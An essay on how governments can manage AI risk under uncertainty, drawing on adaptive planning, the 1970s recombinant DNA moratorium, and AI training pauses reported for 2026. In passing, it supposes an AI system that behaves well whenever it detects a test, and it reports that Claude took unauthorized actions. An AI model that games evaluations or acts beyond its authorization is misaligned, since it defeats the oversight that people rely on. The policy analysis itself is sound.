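Waiting for information assumes that the regulator will still be able to act on it. The British scholar David Collingridge doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1900s, a British royal commission on motor cars worried about the dust they raised from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen that cities would be built around cars, which later regulators could not have undone even once they understood the problem.

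Collingridge advised governments to make mistakes easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. Governments could, for example, prefer technologies that come in small units and not let society depend on any one of them too soon. Staged release follows this advice if the early stages stay small enough to stop.

AI regulators also face the evidence dilemma, in which the harm may arrive before the proof. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks an economy will suffer. Winter and Bullock add that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. If they start only when the danger is obvious, they may be too late, even if companies and consumers do not yet depend on the technology.

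### Adaptive plans

An *adaptive plan* states in advance which observations will trigger which policy changes. The Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a widely used version, *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals. They then list the measures that could replace it and check which early choices would rule out later ones. The result resembles a metro map, with lines that end and stations where one can change. Finally, they choose *signposts* to monitor and *triggers*, the values at which they will act.

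Under London's plan for flooding on the Thames, officials monitor sea level and the condition of the defenses, among other things, and review the plan regularly. In 2023 they moved the deadline for raising some of the defenses 15 years earlier, to 2050.

A trigger must leave enough time for the response. Suppose a flood barrier will fail when the sea has risen by 50 centimeters, the sea is rising by one centimeter a year, and a new barrier takes 20 years to build. The trigger should then be a rise of 30 centimeters. Setting a trigger is harder when a technology improves by doubling. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond, it must act when the ability is at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, it must act at a sixty-fourth, when the danger will look remote. Such an acceleration is realistic. ABC News'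 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

An adaptive plan can help people who disagree about probabilities. Suppose each stage of a release has a 50% chance of revealing a hazard if one exists. The regulator should move to full release once the probability of hazard falls below 3.1%. By Bayes's rule, someone who starts at 5% needs to see one clean stage, and someone who starts at 20% needs to see three. They can agree on a three-stage plan, which makes the first person wait only two extra stages. But they also have to agree on how likely each stage is to reveal a hazard. If an AI system behaves well whenever it detects a test, and each stage therefore has only a 5% chance of revealing a hazard, the second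 person would need 41 clean stages.

### Who controls the trigger

AI companies' safety policies resemble adaptive plans because they name AI abilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. They differ from a flood plan mainly in who sets the trigger, who checks whether it has been reached, and who makes sure someone acts.

| Plan | Who sets the trigger | Who observes it | Who enforces the response |
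|---|---|---|---|
| Operating rules for the Colorado River | Federal government | Anyone who can read the reservoir levels | Federal government, which runs the dams |
| An AI company's own safety policy | The company | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | The company |
| The law that Anthropic's chief executive proposes | Congress and a federal agency | The company, licensed testers and evaluators inside the company | A federal agency that could block training or release |

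A company that controls all three can change the trigger when it becomes inconvenient. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic dropped the promise because competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic may have been right that pausing while rivals continued would achieve little, but a trigger that binds a company only when its rivals also stop gives the public little protection in a race, when the public is most likely to need it.

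Triggers set by law have a different weakness: they go out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency update such definitions, though this gives unelected officials more power.

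### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best-known case of scientists pausing to learn before going ahead began when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg put off the experiment after colleagues objected. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do it.

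In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

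In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments, but they applied only to researchers with federal money. Meanwhile, scientists tested the danger and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Experiments on mice also showed that a tumor virus's DNA was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few or no special precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

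This worked well as an adaptive plan. The moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered few experiments, so it delayed little research. Most of the useful evidence came afterward, from experiments under containment, which favors staged release over a long moratorium. Some biologists, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the episode an overreaction. But by then they knew the technology was fairly safe, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

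The case is a weaker guide to technologies that companies or militaries are competing to develop. In 1974 a small community of scientists did this research, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly anyone expected to make money from it soon. Compliance became harder once people expected to profit. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the gene for insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece of DNA.

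The moratorium probably reduced the risk of a laboratory accident, but it did nothing to stop a government from deliberately developing biological weapons. The organizers of Asilomar had left such weapons off the agenda. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union, which had signed the 1972 treaty banning them, started a large secret program to develop them using genetic engineering.

### Three ways to keep options open for AI

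Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it later. They call this *radical optionality*, and the published essay starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
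3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

A preview of the essay by Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits will likely outweigh the risks. The published version omits it but still relies on the rough rule that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Someone who doubts that this rule holds for AI could accept the other four assumptions and still want restrictions today.

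Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give the government information or staff. Companies would report on their models, the law would protect employees who warned the government of dangers, and public agencies would hire experts and test new systems. Better security would stop foreign governments from stealing models, which matters because delaying a model's release is of little use if a rival already has it. Some rules would take effect only when a stated condition was met. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be small. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

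They are willing to spend almost unlimited public money, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. The same expected-value reasoning would seem to justify losing some innovation too. They resist that conclusion partly because AI might itself prevent a catastrophe and partly because authoritarian countries would continue the research.

Critics may fear that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They also leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn them against its opponents. That worry is sensible, but without such powers an agency might detect a dangerous system and have no authority to stop it.

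The larger difficulty is that avoiding restrictions now is also a choice, and it may be irreversible. Better information makes full release more valuable to the regulator only if she can still act on it afterward. If she can, radical optionality works much like staged release. If a hazardous system does its damage too quickly, the information will come too late for her to stop it.

For misuse of AI, such as hacking and biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or require closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting access to AI models is brittle, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They want strong justification for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden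 companies that did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking.

Resilience works no matter which country releases the technology. If it cut the loss from full release in the regulator's table from 1,000 to 300 and changed nothing else, full release would beat staged release at any probability of hazard below 11.1%, up from 3.1%. But if the loss were a million, the same 70% cut would raise the threshold only from 0.003% to 0.01%. The case for resilience is much stronger for hacking than for a loss of control over AI, because hospitals and power companies can't prepare to recover from human extinction.

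Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This weakens their proposal somewhat, since a government that coordinates badly now may still do so when it needs resilience most.

The third proposal is *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and preserving the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. This combines resilience with keeping options open, and officials can begin without agreeing on how likely harm is. They will still have to choose between the guide's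 aims when money is short or the aims conflict. Restricting a model's release may be the surest way to limit the spread of harm from it, but Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid such restrictions.

### The training pauses of 2026

Some AI companies have recently tried waiting. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models after finding that its forthcoming Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the start of September Anthropic had also paused some training, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude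 took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow any particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

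These pauses show that companies can slow down briefly in the middle of a race. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, though perhaps for other reasons. The pauses are weak as adaptive plans. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will judge that progress itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), said of the earlier pauses that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

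Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR, employee-like access to its models. This access helps with observing a trigger but not with enforcing one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing such evaluators with bank regulators, because banks obey their regulators under threat of serious government penalties.

The delay will also postpone dangerous AI very little, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The project expects more from a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period, and its chief executive, Dario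 Amodei, suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Waiting period | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that companies keep the waiting period in force as AI takes over more of the research. If the estimates are roughly right, the six-week delay is worthwhile for Anthropic's safety staff, who get six weeks to work on the next model's safeguards while dangerous abilities arrive only a few days later. It does almost nothing for governments, which would get only those few extra days to prepare.

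Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop the technology first. ABC News reports him as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay therefore carries little risk of being overtaken by a rival, while a delay of several years would very likely let one overtake. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he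 would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.
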